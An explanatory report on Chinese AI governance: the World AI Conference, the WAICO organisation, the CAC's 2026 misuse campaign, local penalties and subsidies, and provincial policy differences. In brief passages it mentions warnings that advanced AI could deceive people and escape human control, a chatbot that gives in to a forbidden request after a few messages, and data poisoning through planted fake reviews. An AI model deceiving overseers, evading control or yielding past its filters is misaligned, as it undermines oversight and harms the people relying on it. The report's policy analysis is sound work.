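Shanghai has held the World AI Conference (WAIC) every year since 2018. The National Development and Reform Commission and other national bodies host it jointly with the city government, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Governance Events* (2026), a translated article from Xinhua's magazine 瞭望.

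The conference is both a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting. In July 2026, vice-mayor Chen Jie said Shanghai was hosting it to become an internationally influential centre for AI, through breakthroughs in models and chips and wider use of the technology (Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026)). Chen also called it "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector" (Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026)).

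The diplomatic part has grown quickly. Li Qiang became the first premier to attend, in 2024, and attended again in 2025. The 2025 ministerial meeting included China and more than 30 other countries and international organisations, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). About 80 took part in the equivalent meeting in 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), and Xi Jinping gave the opening speech.

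Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the conference in 2025, out of more than 100, compared with 15 in 2024. In 2025, one of the conference's main sessions was explicitly about safety for the first time. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, organised the session. Shanghai's executive vice-mayor, Wu Wei, opened it with a call for global consensus.

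#### From the Shanghai Declaration to the Action Plan

The 2024 conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Its passage on safety emphasised data security and privacy, and called for AI technology that people can review, monitor and trace. The declaration is a non-binding statement of principles.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the 2025 conference released, is much more specific. Its 13 proposals include:

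- shared platforms for AI safety tests that countries would recognise mutually
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- risk assessments and emergency response
- ways of tracing misuse
- safety guidelines for open-source communities

A working version of the first two would be a real advance in international AI safety, but the plan has no clear route to one. Concordia AI pointed out that the conference had issued the plan, not the central government directly, and that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

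A year later, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, told reporters that China had "advanced the implementation" of the plan. The ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) lists the conference itself and help for developing countries as examples, but does not mention a testing platform or a system for sharing threats.

The 2026 conference added two more documents, an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan.

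#### Meetings around the conference

Some of the most direct discussion of severe risks took place outside the official programme. In the week before the 2025 conference, Chinese and foreign scientists met in Shanghai for the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety. Their statement, the Shanghai Consensus, warned that advanced systems might deceive people and escape human control. It called for safety assurances from developers, limits on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

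The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, as well as researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They signed as experts, so the statement doesn't commit the city or any government.

Hinton also met Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, who spoke of building a global framework for AI governance. Chen is the city's most senior official and a member of the Politburo, so meeting him can give visitors access to the national leadership that meeting most provincial leaders can't.

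### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the 2025 conference, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos.

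#### Progress since July

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). That brings the total to 37, or 38 if the original 29 didn't include China. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) puts the number of founding members in November at 38.

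On 6 November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes described the organisation at the time as still preparing to become fully operational, with a focus on practical partnerships and on building skills and capacity in developing countries.

That focus makes safety testing unlikely to be an early priority. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives four experts' views of the conference, which three of them attended. Alvin Wang Graylin calls WAICO an "infrastructure-and-capacity initiative" for the Global South and notes that no major Western democracy was among the founders.

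Graylin describes two interpretations of how WAICO relates to the United Nations, which held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva less than two weeks before the signing. In one, WAICO competes with the UN, and China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the other, WAICO complements a proposed UN fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing power. Graylin thinks the competitive view is right about China's intent, but the complementary view better describes what WAICO would do.

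Members seem to want this kind of help. In the UN dialogue, governments gave priority to capacity building, while most non-government groups that made submissions ranked safety first. Training could also improve safety if it taught regulators how to test models or investigate failures. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, though Graylin and colleagues don't describe what the courses would teach.

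### What Shanghai does and what Beijing decides

WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, but the central government proposed it, signed the agreement and recruited the members.

| Task | Shanghai | Central government |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Conference | Co-hosts it and sends city leaders to speak | Co-hosts it, sends national leaders and conducts the diplomacy |
| WAICO | Provides the headquarters location | Proposed it, signed and ratified the agreement, and invites members |
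| International AI centres | Houses them in local institutions | Conducts relations with the UN and foreign governments |
| Technical work | Local laboratories and universities supply experts | Ministries and national committees set the rules |

The Foreign Ministry's announcement of the signing gives no budget or staff numbers for WAICO and doesn't specify how Shanghai and the central government will share the costs.

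Shanghai's own international work is mostly about industry. By April 2026, the city had AI cooperation arrangements with 38 countries, covering industrial partnerships and technical exchanges, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. WAICO also has 38 members, but this is probably a coincidence, since Shanghai's figure predates the WAICO agreement.

Three international centres also operate from Shanghai:

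- **The China-BRICS AI centre** opened an operating base in January 2025 at a business incubator in Xuhui district. It connects companies and resources from the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia and India.
- **A centre of excellence for AI in industry and manufacturing**, part of a UN-linked alliance, began substantive work in July 2025. It aims to attract projects, technology and talent.
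- **The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance** has its secretariat at Fudan University. It organises international dialogue on governance and training for other countries.

Only the Fudan centre deals mainly with governance. Its forum at the 2026 conference included a discussion among members of a Global AI Capacity Development Network (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026)). Such a network could spread testing methods between countries without a treaty, since universities can share research and train one another's staff.

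### Beijing, Guangdong and the border regions

Beijing has fewer major events for AI diplomacy but more of the institutions that work on international rules. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the account by Graylin and colleagues, sees Shanghai as building the technical tools for evaluating advanced models and Beijing as developing the concepts and international standards that determine which risks to evaluate.

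Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works on international evaluation standards and ways for countries to cooperate on safety. The university has also published reports on the outcomes of its 2024 and 2025 forums on AI cooperation and governance, the second as *Outcome Report* (2026). A group led by the scientist Zeng Yi at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies catastrophic risks and highly autonomous agents.

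The division between Shanghai and Beijing isn't complete. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director chairs the national working group on AI safety standards, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has its own evaluation platform. Tsinghua is in Beijing, but it is a national university, so its forums are weak evidence of the city government's policy.

#### Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao

Guangdong's closest partners, Hong Kong and Macao, are part of China but have separate legal systems. Cooperation with them doesn't need an international treaty, but it raises some of the same practical problems, such as whether a regulator on one side will accept a test done on the other, so the region is a useful place to try out mutual recognition.

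Some groundwork for international cooperation already exists. Shenzhen has a generative AI safety laboratory in Hetao, next to Hong Kong. According to Graylin, Hong Kong is trying to position itself as a place to test AI under supervision and to connect Chinese and Western standards. Hong Kong also has its own language model, HKGAI, which the government used to build a document assistant that more than 70 government departments were trialling by April 2025.

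Laboratories in Hetao and Hong Kong could run the same safety test on HKGAI and a mainland model and compare the results. A laboratory has opened near the border, but that isn't evidence that anyone has made this comparison.

#### Guangxi and Chongqing

Guangxi borders Vietnam, and its capital, Nanning, hosts the annual China-ASEAN Expo, a trade fair with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. This gives the region an obvious role in AI training and trade with South-East Asia. The national government is expanding the same links. In July 2026 Xi announced an AI cooperation centre with ASEAN, and Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam have signed the WAICO agreement. Most of these steps are about access to AI, though a training centre could also teach safety.

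Chongqing is an inland city with rail freight routes to Europe and a trade corridor to South-East Asia. Its companies would benefit commercially if foreign regulators accepted Chinese tests, particularly for cars and robots. But the monitoring and emergency measures in the safety chapter of its 2026 plan deal with supervision within the city.

Local incentives also favour trade over safety. Graylin reports that superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A new export agreement would help with at least two of these. An agreement to share information about AI failures might prevent a serious accident, but its benefits would be hard to see in an annual assessment.

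### Shared tests, incident exchange and mutual recognition

Local cooperation has produced meetings, institutions and research, but the practical safety arrangements were still proposals at the time of the 2026 conference.

| Arrangement | Closest step so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | The 2025 Action Plan proposes common testing platforms | An operator, an agreed test and participating countries |
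| Incident exchange | The same plan proposes sharing information about threats | A definition of an incident and a channel for reports |
| Mutual recognition | The plan proposes it, and the head of the national working group has called for exploring it | An agreement between regulators |

The 2025 conference also had a side workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its organisers included Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua. The workshop brought together people from several continents who might need to contact each other in an emergency.

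At a 2026 session on cooperation, participants discussed a more concrete proposal, which Graylin considered the strongest practical one of the week. Countries would keep their own AI laws but agree on common incident categories, a standard report format and thresholds for deciding which cases are urgent. The model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on procedures to keep naval encounters from escalating. The comparison is useful because the two countries were still adversaries at the time.

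Mutual recognition of safety tests would be harder. A Shanghai company selling an AI agent in Kazakhstan, for instance, might want the Kazakh regulator to accept a test carried out in Shanghai. The two countries would have to agree on what the test covers, trust the laboratory and give its results legal effect. Shanghai could fund the laboratory and invite Kazakh experts to check its methods, but legal effect would require national regulators and perhaps a treaty.

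Even Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most capable local laboratory, lacks some of the standing this would require. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval in China. The laboratory also develops models that compete with the ones it might evaluate. A foreign regulator would have good reason to question relying on results that China's own regulators don't have to use.

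The choice of test also matters. Graylin's contacts, like Colville, saw security and control of information as the regulators' main concern, and Graylin expects proposals about losing control of AI to make little progress. Cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons looks more promising. Kazakhstan's regulator might well want to know whether an agent would help a criminal break into a hospital network, but would have much less use for a test of whether it upholds China's core socialist values.

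## How the provisions are carried out and enforced

Local governments deal with AI companies in two main ways. Their cyberspace offices inspect and penalise companies, mostly under national rules, while their industry departments offer companies money under local policies.

### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

On 30 April 2026 the CAC launched a four-month campaign against AI misuse, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The CAC chose the targets and told local cyberspace offices to pursue them. Its July report on the first phase lists four targets. The table compares them with the closest clauses in local AI policies.

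| Target | What it might look like | Closest clause in the local texts |
|---|---|---|
| Models without filing or registration | A public chatbot with no filing number | Beijing and Shanghai offered to guide companies through algorithm filing |
| Weak safety review and filtering | A chatbot that refuses a forbidden request, then gives in a few messages later | Several cities planned testing platforms that companies may use |
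| Data poisoning | Fake reviews planted online so that chatbots recommend a product | Anhui supported research on what is probably the same kind of attack |
| Missing labels | A downloaded picture with no sign that AI made it | None in the Shenzhen and Shanghai texts |

The local clauses offer help, facilities or research support, and none creates the duties that the campaign enforced. The campaign didn't target the subjects of Shenzhen's and Shanghai's firmest clauses, such as ethics review and the assessment of high-risk applications.

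The second phase moved from AI products to how people use them. The CAC's September report lists false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children as the main targets. The table also includes results from a similar campaign a year earlier, which CGTN reported in *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

| | April to June 2025 | First phase, 2026 | Second phase, 2026 |
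|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites and apps | Over 3,500 | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.6 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

The first phase in 2026 reached four times as many products as the 2025 campaign did in a similar period, and removed about six times as much content. People were using far more AI by then, so the increase doesn't show that a given violation had become more likely to lead to a penalty.

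The product figures are also hard to interpret because the CAC counts products it "dealt with" (处置). This could mean anything from ordering a small fix to shutting down an app, and the CAC didn't publish a breakdown. It also didn't report how many products the offices inspected and found acceptable, so readers can't use these figures to estimate how common violations are.

The first phase also removed more than 1,300 AI-related goods from sale and took down nine open datasets. One bad dataset could affect many products, because anyone can download it and train a model on it, so the datasets matter even though there were far fewer of them than the 6 million posts. The CAC didn't name the datasets or explain what was wrong with them. Their removal shows that regulators can act against open-source material, even though publishing a model's weights apparently doesn't require filing.

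#### What counted as misuse

The CAC's September report groups its examples into seven kinds of violation. Six are about accounts that posted or promoted something:

- rewritten versions of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*, with changed characters and lurid plots
- fake disaster and rescue scenes, and AI presenters who misled older people into buying things
- celebrities' faces and voices in vulgar or romantic videos
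- violent or frightening images
- disturbing videos for or about children
- software that runs social media accounts automatically and imitates real people in the comments

The seventh involved several platforms that hosted AI agents whose cover pictures, descriptions or conversations contained pornography or other material harmful to children. The CAC listed warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as the penalties for operators that refused to fix the problem.

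Some of these cases involve serious harm. A fake rescue video could send people to the wrong place during a flood, and automated accounts could make a false story look popular. But none of the examples involves a model helping someone build a weapon or break into a network, or an agent ignoring its instructions. The September report gives almost no information about how regulators would handle such a case.

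### How five local offices worked

The CAC's two reports describe the methods of selected local offices. Jiangsu appears only in the first.

| Office | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Combined platforms' own checks with routine inspections, technical screening and tips | Pushed platforms to recognise new variants of forbidden content |
| Shanghai | Set separate requirements for each type of platform, and had platforms improve their complaint channels and publish notices | Pushed platforms to audit themselves, and gave the public a "knowledge pack" on AI risks |
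| Zhejiang | Examined models' filters, training data and exposure to data poisoning | Gave major platforms individual advice on compliance and penalised some of the worst apps |
| Jiangsu | Collected complaints about five kinds of violation and checked them | Not described |
| Guangdong | Had several departments work together on technical inspections, human review, site visits and summonses | Held regular meetings with major platforms and followed up on individual apps |

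Zhejiang's first-phase work came closest to testing AI systems. Its office had companies make their models better at judging the meaning of a request and run frequent regression tests (高频回归测试). In a regression test, a developer repeats old tests after changing a system, to check that the change hasn't brought back an old problem or caused a new one. Such testing suits chatbots because a filter that blocks one harmful request can easily miss the same request in different words.

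Beijing and Shanghai relied heavily on platforms' own checks, while Jiangsu relied heavily on public complaints. Jiangsu's complaint channel covered five violations, including data poisoning. Complaints are a weak tool against data poisoning because a poisoned chatbot can give a false answer that sounds reasonable.

The descriptions come from the CAC, which had an interest in showing that its campaign worked. They don't include results for each province, so they can't show whether Guangdong was stricter than Beijing or whether Zhejiang's tests made its models safer. Neither report mentions a local AI regulation, although Shanghai and Shenzhen (in Guangdong) each have one.

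#### Why provincial totals can mislead

Shanghai did publish its own figures in 2025. By mid-June that year, its office had removed more than 820,000 posts, penalised over 1,400 accounts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The national totals came out about a week later. If the two sets of figures use the same definitions, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of all the removed content:

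820,000 ÷ 960,000 ≈ 0.85

Its share of penalised accounts would be much smaller, at about 38%.

It is unlikely that 85% of China's AI misuse took place in Shanghai. The city's office supervises large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and the shopping company PDD, whose users live all over the country. A fake video that someone in Gansu posts on Bilibili may count as a Shanghai case. A high total may therefore reflect where platforms have their headquarters more than how active an office is. The definitions could also differ.

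### Local penalties and the law behind them

Provincial offices were penalising AI companies well before the 2026 campaign. In the first half of 2024, Chongqing regulators took action against three providers for offering generative AI services illegally and a fourth for spreading illegal content, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024). Districts can be involved too. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* describes an investigation of a platform in Rongchang, a district of Chongqing, that ended in penalties.

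The CAC's list of ten typical cases from 15 September 2026 describes two newer cases in more detail, although the CAC concealed the companies' names. The list mostly covers hacked websites, data leaks and misuse of personal information. The table also includes the ByteDance labelling cases from April for comparison.

| Case | Violation | Rules cited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four providers in Chongqing, 2024 | Illegal AI services or illegal content | Generative AI rules and Cybersecurity Law | Penalties, details not reported |
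| Three ByteDance products, April 2026 | Ineffective labelling | Cybersecurity Law, generative AI measures and labelling measures | Orders to fix the problem and warnings |
| Sichuan company, September 2026 | No labels and no proper safety assessment | Deep synthesis provisions, labelling measures and national rules on safety assessment | Service taken offline |
| Jiangsu company, September 2026 | No safety assessment | Generative AI measures and national rules on safety assessment | Order to fix the problem, discipline for those responsible and a warning |

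The Sichuan company ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that could chat and generate pictures. It added no visible labels, including on exported pictures, and left the required information out of the files' metadata.

The Jiangsu company ran two websites as an "API relay" (API中转站), a single service that connects users to several companies' models. The operator doesn't train a model, but it still has to assess the risks because it offers AI to the public. A relay can make supervision harder, because a user who gets a dangerous answer may not know which company's model produced it.

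Many companies seem to misunderstand this duty. In *企业AI备案了吗？*, 朱凯 and 吕品一 (2026), of the law firm 金诚同达, describe a company that added a filed model to its own product and assumed the model's filing was enough. The local cyberspace office disagreed during an inspection and had the company fix the problem.

Local offices also have to judge harder cases, such as whether a modified model counts as a new one. According to the two lawyers, writing instructions for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents usually doesn't make it a new model, but substantial retraining might. They suggest looking at whether the model's weights changed, whether its abilities changed substantially, who controls it and who is responsible for its answers. Two provinces could reasonably judge the same product differently, so one might require only local registration while the other requires a full filing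 with the national CAC.

#### Small penalties

Neither the Sichuan nor the Jiangsu company was fined, while six of the other eight cases on the CAC's list ended in fines. One of those fined was a property company in Chongqing that had collected about 5,000 images or other records of customers' faces without their separate consent. The difference fits the rules, because the laws on cybersecurity and personal data set their own fines and the labelling measures don't. However, the CAC chose these ten cases as examples, so they can't establish a general pattern.

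A penalty can be severe even without a fine. A small company whose only product is a mini-program could lose much more by going offline than by paying a fine. But a warning does little harm to a company with two websites if it can complete the assessment and carry on.

#### No case under a local AI regulation

Every one of these penalties whose legal basis is known was imposed under national rules. Shenzhen and Shanghai may still have enforced their AI regulations.

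First, the CAC's lists may leave out some cases. Cyberspace offices mainly enforce the CAC's rules and the national laws on networks and data, so a case that Shenzhen's industry bureau handled might never appear on a CAC list. An official could also have settled a minor violation with advice or a meeting, as Shanghai's regulation allows, and published nothing.

The other reason is that neither regulation sets its own fines. A city that penalised a violation would have to use an existing law, and its decision might cite only that law. The Chongqing face recognition case shows how much the two levels overlap. Shanghai's regulation requires safeguards for face recognition, but Chongqing could punish the property company without such a local rule.

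A local regulation would matter most where it imposes a duty that national law doesn't. The strongest evidence of enforcement would therefore be a case about such a duty, such as Shenzhen's duty to explain algorithms used for public decisions.

### Money as a form of regulation

Local governments have more freedom in how they use money than in how they penalize companies. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, argue that this makes money a regulatory tool. In their account, the central government sets goals, and local governments use subsidies, tax relief, land and investment funds to get private companies to pursue them.

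The two legal scholars examined company constitutions, government contracts, policy documents and news reports, and included case studies of companies such as Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. They sorted the state's relations with AI companies by whether it acted as investor, regulator or buyer. They didn't try to measure how well any of the methods worked, so they can explain how a subsidy might influence a company but not how much it did.

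On average, the state owned 6.17% of each of 15 leading companies that the science ministry had named as national AI champions. Ten had no state shareholding, and the largest state share was 41.6%, in the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. Even a small share can bring influence through a board seat or a "golden share", a stake of around 1% that gives its holder special rights, such as a veto over important decisions.

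Most of the investors in the study's examples are national, including a fund under the CAC and a subsidiary of the state telecoms company China Mobile. A more local investor, Shenzhen Investment Holdings, owned 5.29% of the insurer and technology company Ping An. The chairman of Shenzhen Investment Holdings sat on Ping An's board and on the committee that advises on strategy. A city could use such a seat to ask about safety testing, but the study's evidence is about long-term plans and major investments.

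**Regulator.** Cheng and Lim found that local governments support different parts of the industry. Guizhou, a mountainous province with a cool climate and hydropower, attracted data centres with cheap electricity and land. Shenzhen concentrated on uses of AI, and Shandong on robots for its factories. The authors also argue that officials delay or relax rules to attract companies:

- Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis commercially in 2022, before any national law covered liability for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024, the year one of them hit a pedestrian.
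- Shenzhen let the delivery company Meituan run commercial drone trials from 2021. The national aviation regulator gave formal approval in 2023.
- Shaanxi allowed the retailer JD.com to test delivery drones across the province in 2017, a year before the national regulator made it the leader of an official pilot.

National rules were missing or incomplete in all three cases, so the cases are better evidence of local governments acting before the national government than of local governments ignoring its rules. The pattern may be weaker for generative AI, which none of the cases involves. Chatbots have had detailed national rules since 2023, which leaves local officials less room to experiment in this way.

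Personal relations could still soften enforcement. Cheng and Lim cite research by Hanming Fang and colleagues, who analysed 6,541 annual observations of Chinese companies from 2007 to 2018. The companies spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed, apparently to build relations with the new leaders. The finding covers companies in general, and building relations with officials doesn't prove that they overlooked violations.

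Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict how Chinese AI companies may use government data, and that companies often develop products with public, synthetic or their own data instead. They dispute the common view that these companies benefit from easy access to government data, for example through surveillance contracts.

A government that can use a contract to restrict how data is used could also use one to require safety tests. Cities could then make testing compulsory for some products without passing a statute. Shanghai's 2023 measures took a small step in this direction by supporting public institutions that prefer tested models.

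### What the money is for

Shanghai's 2025 vouchers for computing power, models and data totaled 1 billion yuan. Shenzhen offers up to 700 million yuan a year, according to figures from its industry bureau that Cheng and Lim cite. Up to 500 million is for developing and training models, 100 million for using them, and 100 million for applying AI in fields such as advanced manufacturing and scientific research.

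None of these categories is specifically for safety, though some of the money may still support it. A company could use a computing voucher to run safety tests, and a city could fund a laboratory that works on both safety and performance. Shanghai AI Laboratory does both, so counting all or none of its budget as safety spending would be misleading. Without a breakdown of such budgets, it is unclear how either city's spending on safety compares with its spending on computing power.

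The published sums still affect companies' choices. A start-up in Shenzhen can see in advance that training a model may qualify for support, but it has to find out whether the same grant would cover an extra month of testing the model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

Newer programmes extend the support to agents. In July 2026, Wuhan proposed subsidising companies' token costs, according to Merits & Tree's July bulletin. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. An agent that works for hours can use a great many, so the subsidy would make it cheaper to run agents on longer and larger tasks. Wuhan also proposed support for demonstration projects and for consumers who buy smart devices.

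A city could attach safety conditions to such a subsidy, for example by paying only for agents that log their actions and have a working stop switch. These conditions would be easier to enforce than a general promise to strengthen safety, because the city could withhold payment until the company showed that the switch worked.

### Plans that ended in 2025

Several local AI plans ended in 2025, including Beijing's "AI+" plan, Shanghai's measures on large models and Anhui's plan for general-purpose AI. Their industrial targets are not always easy to check, but their safety tasks are harder to check.

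Beijing aimed for 1,000 successful AI applications by the end of 2025. By autumn 2026 the city had about 677 filed or registered services, but that total leaves out internal uses of AI, so it doesn't show that the city missed its target. To show whether it met the target, the city would need to publish its own list of applications and define "successful".

Anhui's call for safety tests before products went on sale was so vague that even a well-informed outsider would struggle to tell whether the province had carried it out. Shanghai's plan for a testing centre is more concrete, because an outsider could look for the centre's name, the models it had tested and the share that failed on safety.

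It is unclear whether Beijing, Shanghai or Anhui published a review of the safety tasks in these plans. A department can finish a task and report it only to its superiors, so the lack of a public review would not show inaction, but it would make it hard for other provinces to learn which measures worked.

The CAC regularly publishes totals that let anyone follow the filing system's growth, but no comparable figures are published on how many models a city has tested for dangerous abilities. Chongqing could include such figures in the midterm evaluation of its 2026–2030 plan if it started collecting them now.

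## Why provinces differ and what it shows about national and local roles

Local safety clauses range from Hangzhou's proposed checks on open-source technology to Chongqing's targets for AI content. Four explanations are possible, and the documents' dates and wording can help test them.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Local trials | A local clause comes first, and a later national rule reuses its design |
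| Copying | Local texts follow a central document and repeat its wording |
| Competition for AI companies | Local texts offer money and lighter checks, and refer to rival places |
| Local conditions | Clauses match a place's industry, expertise and legal powers |

The idea of local trials comes mainly from the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who called the process "experimentation under hierarchy". Central leaders let a few places try a policy, choose the versions that work and spread them across the country.

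Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, argue that the central government has become more involved in policy experimentation under Xi Jinping. In the national programme they studied, which encouraged start-ups, the central government issued general guidance, provinces adapted it and reported back, and the central government then revised its rules. Fujian, which faces Taiwan, used the programme to attract young Taiwanese, while Guangdong used it to attract high-tech companies. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* reaches a similar conclusion from two cities' efforts to attract foreign investment, arguing that local officials are now obliged to experiment.

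If this newer account is right, provinces should differ in how they apply national AI policy but seldom act before it.

### How provinces took up the 2017 plan

The most detailed evidence on provincial AI policies comes from Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*. They collected 580 documents that provincial governments issued between 2017 and 2022, mostly by searching two policy databases for titles containing "artificial intelligence". They found that by May 2023, 24 of the 31 provincial-level jurisdictions had a long-term plan that cited the national AI plan of 2017.

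To compare priorities, the researchers counted references to subjects such as national security and international competition.

| Subject | Mentions in the national plan | Mentions in all the provincial plans together |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between countries | 14 | 11 |
| National security | 8 | 4 |
| Defence | 11 | 14 |

The provincial numbers are very small, given that they cover about two dozen plans. The plans of Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangsu mention none of the three. Most of the references to defence come from provinces with large military industries, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan, which saw a market for AI.

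National and provincial governments agreed much more about growth. The national plan aimed for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. The provinces' targets added up to about 432 billion, almost three times as much, even though only about half of them set one. The researchers estimated some of these figures from targets for nearby years. The provinces were also more interested in applying AI than in the basic theory that the national plan emphasised. Khanal and colleagues cite a 2019 Chinese study of local policy texts by Song and Xia that supports this.

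Anhui's plan is direct evidence of competition between provinces. A main reason Anhui gave for writing it was that other provinces had already published AI plans to gain an advantage.

#### Why some provinces moved faster

The researchers also used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with an outcome when there are too few cases for ordinary statistics. They ranked provinces on four conditions: the strength of their AI companies, the strength of their universities and research institutes, income per person, and political influence. They measured political influence by counting the members of the Party's Central Committee who were born, studied or worked in each province.

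Quick adoption was associated with a combination of strong companies, political influence and weaker universities, found in Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong. Issuing many AI policies was associated with two combinations. Anhui, Fujian and Shandong had strong companies, higher incomes and political influence, while Tianjin and Hubei had strong universities and higher incomes but less political influence.

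Khanal and colleagues suggest that some quick adopters "copy and paste" the national plan, while provinces with more resources take time to adapt it. Beijing, which has the country's strongest AI industry, waited until May 2023. But the study measured when provinces acted and how many policies they issued, not how closely their wording matched the national plan, so it can't show that any province copied. Guangdong was also among the quick adopters, even though it had the resources to write its own plan.

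Guangxi doesn't fit the pattern. It ranked low on all four conditions but was one of the most active provinces in AI policy. The paper attributes this to enthusiastic leaders who hoped to build trade with South-East Asia.

The study is limited as evidence about safety because it didn't count clauses on ethics, testing or labelling, and its documents end in 2022, before most policies on large models. It shows that the provinces wanted economic growth from AI, but a province with that aim could still write a careful rule on testing.

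### What the 2026 drafts share

A newer comparison, published in 瞭望 in October 2026, covers eight draft statutes. Guangdong and Jiangsu were preparing provincial statutes, and Guangzhou, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen were preparing city ones. Jiangsu's draft had completed its first reading, and Guangzhou's was about to go to a third.

Much of the safety content in the drafts repeats national rules. The drafts bring together duties on model assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling that ministries had introduced one at a time. The Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou drafts also require generative AI providers to prevent illegal content, review what their services produce and handle emergencies.

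Other parts, such as the risk tiers, came from Shenzhen's and Shanghai's 2022 regulations. Copying therefore explains a good deal, but local governments copy from one another as well as from the central government.

The drafts differ most on subjects where national rules are thin:

- **Jiangsu** would require AI providers to explain decisions that affect people's rights in fields such as health, finance and justice, if the people affected ask.
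- **Hangzhou** would have algorithm providers assess fairness and explain an algorithm's limits to users. It would also act against employers that use AI as a pretext for dismissing workers.
- **Nanjing and Hangzhou** would allow limited trials of new products whose risks are still uncertain.

Hangzhou's draft also reflects competition, as the city wants to be China's leading place for AI innovation. 黄 lists a series of measures described as national firsts, including support for one-person companies, more flexible copyright rules for training data, and graded safety assessment of open-source technology. A city can therefore use a safety clause to stand out, although most of the measures on Hangzhou's list make it easier for companies to operate.

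Local industry explains more of the difference between places' safety provisions than legal power does. Hangzhou has narrower legal powers than Xiamen but appears to have proposed more on safety. Hangzhou's AI companies and robot makers give its officials plenty to regulate and plenty of expertise to draw on.

### Which level acted first?

The table compares early local texts with the national ones on the same subject.

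| Provision | Early local text | National text | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Shenzhen, August 2022 | Central opinions on technology ethics, March 2022 | National |
| Labelling | None in the 2022 regulations | Deep synthesis provisions, in force January 2023 | National |
| Assessment before launch | Shenzhen, August 2022, for high-risk uses | Rules for online services that can influence opinion, 2018 | National for those services, Shenzhen for other AI |
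| Filing of models | Shanghai, September 2022, as a proposal | Algorithm filing, March 2022, then generative AI filing, August 2023 | National for algorithms, Shanghai for models |
| Early warning of AI risks | Shenzhen, August 2022 | National AI plan, 2017 | National as a goal, Shenzhen as a duty |
| Risk tiers for AI in general | Shenzhen, August 2022 | General wording, but no detailed tiers | Local |
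| Sandboxes for AI | Shanghai, September 2022 | Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | Local |
| Alignment | At least one policy from 2023–24 | No binding rule | Nothing to compare |

Risk tiers and sandboxes are the only clear cases of local governments acting first. Shenzhen put risk tiers into Chinese law after the European Commission proposed them for AI in 2021, and the 2026 drafts show that other cities found them useful. Sandboxes, which mainly relax supervision and help companies try out products, are the local idea that has most clearly reached a national plan.

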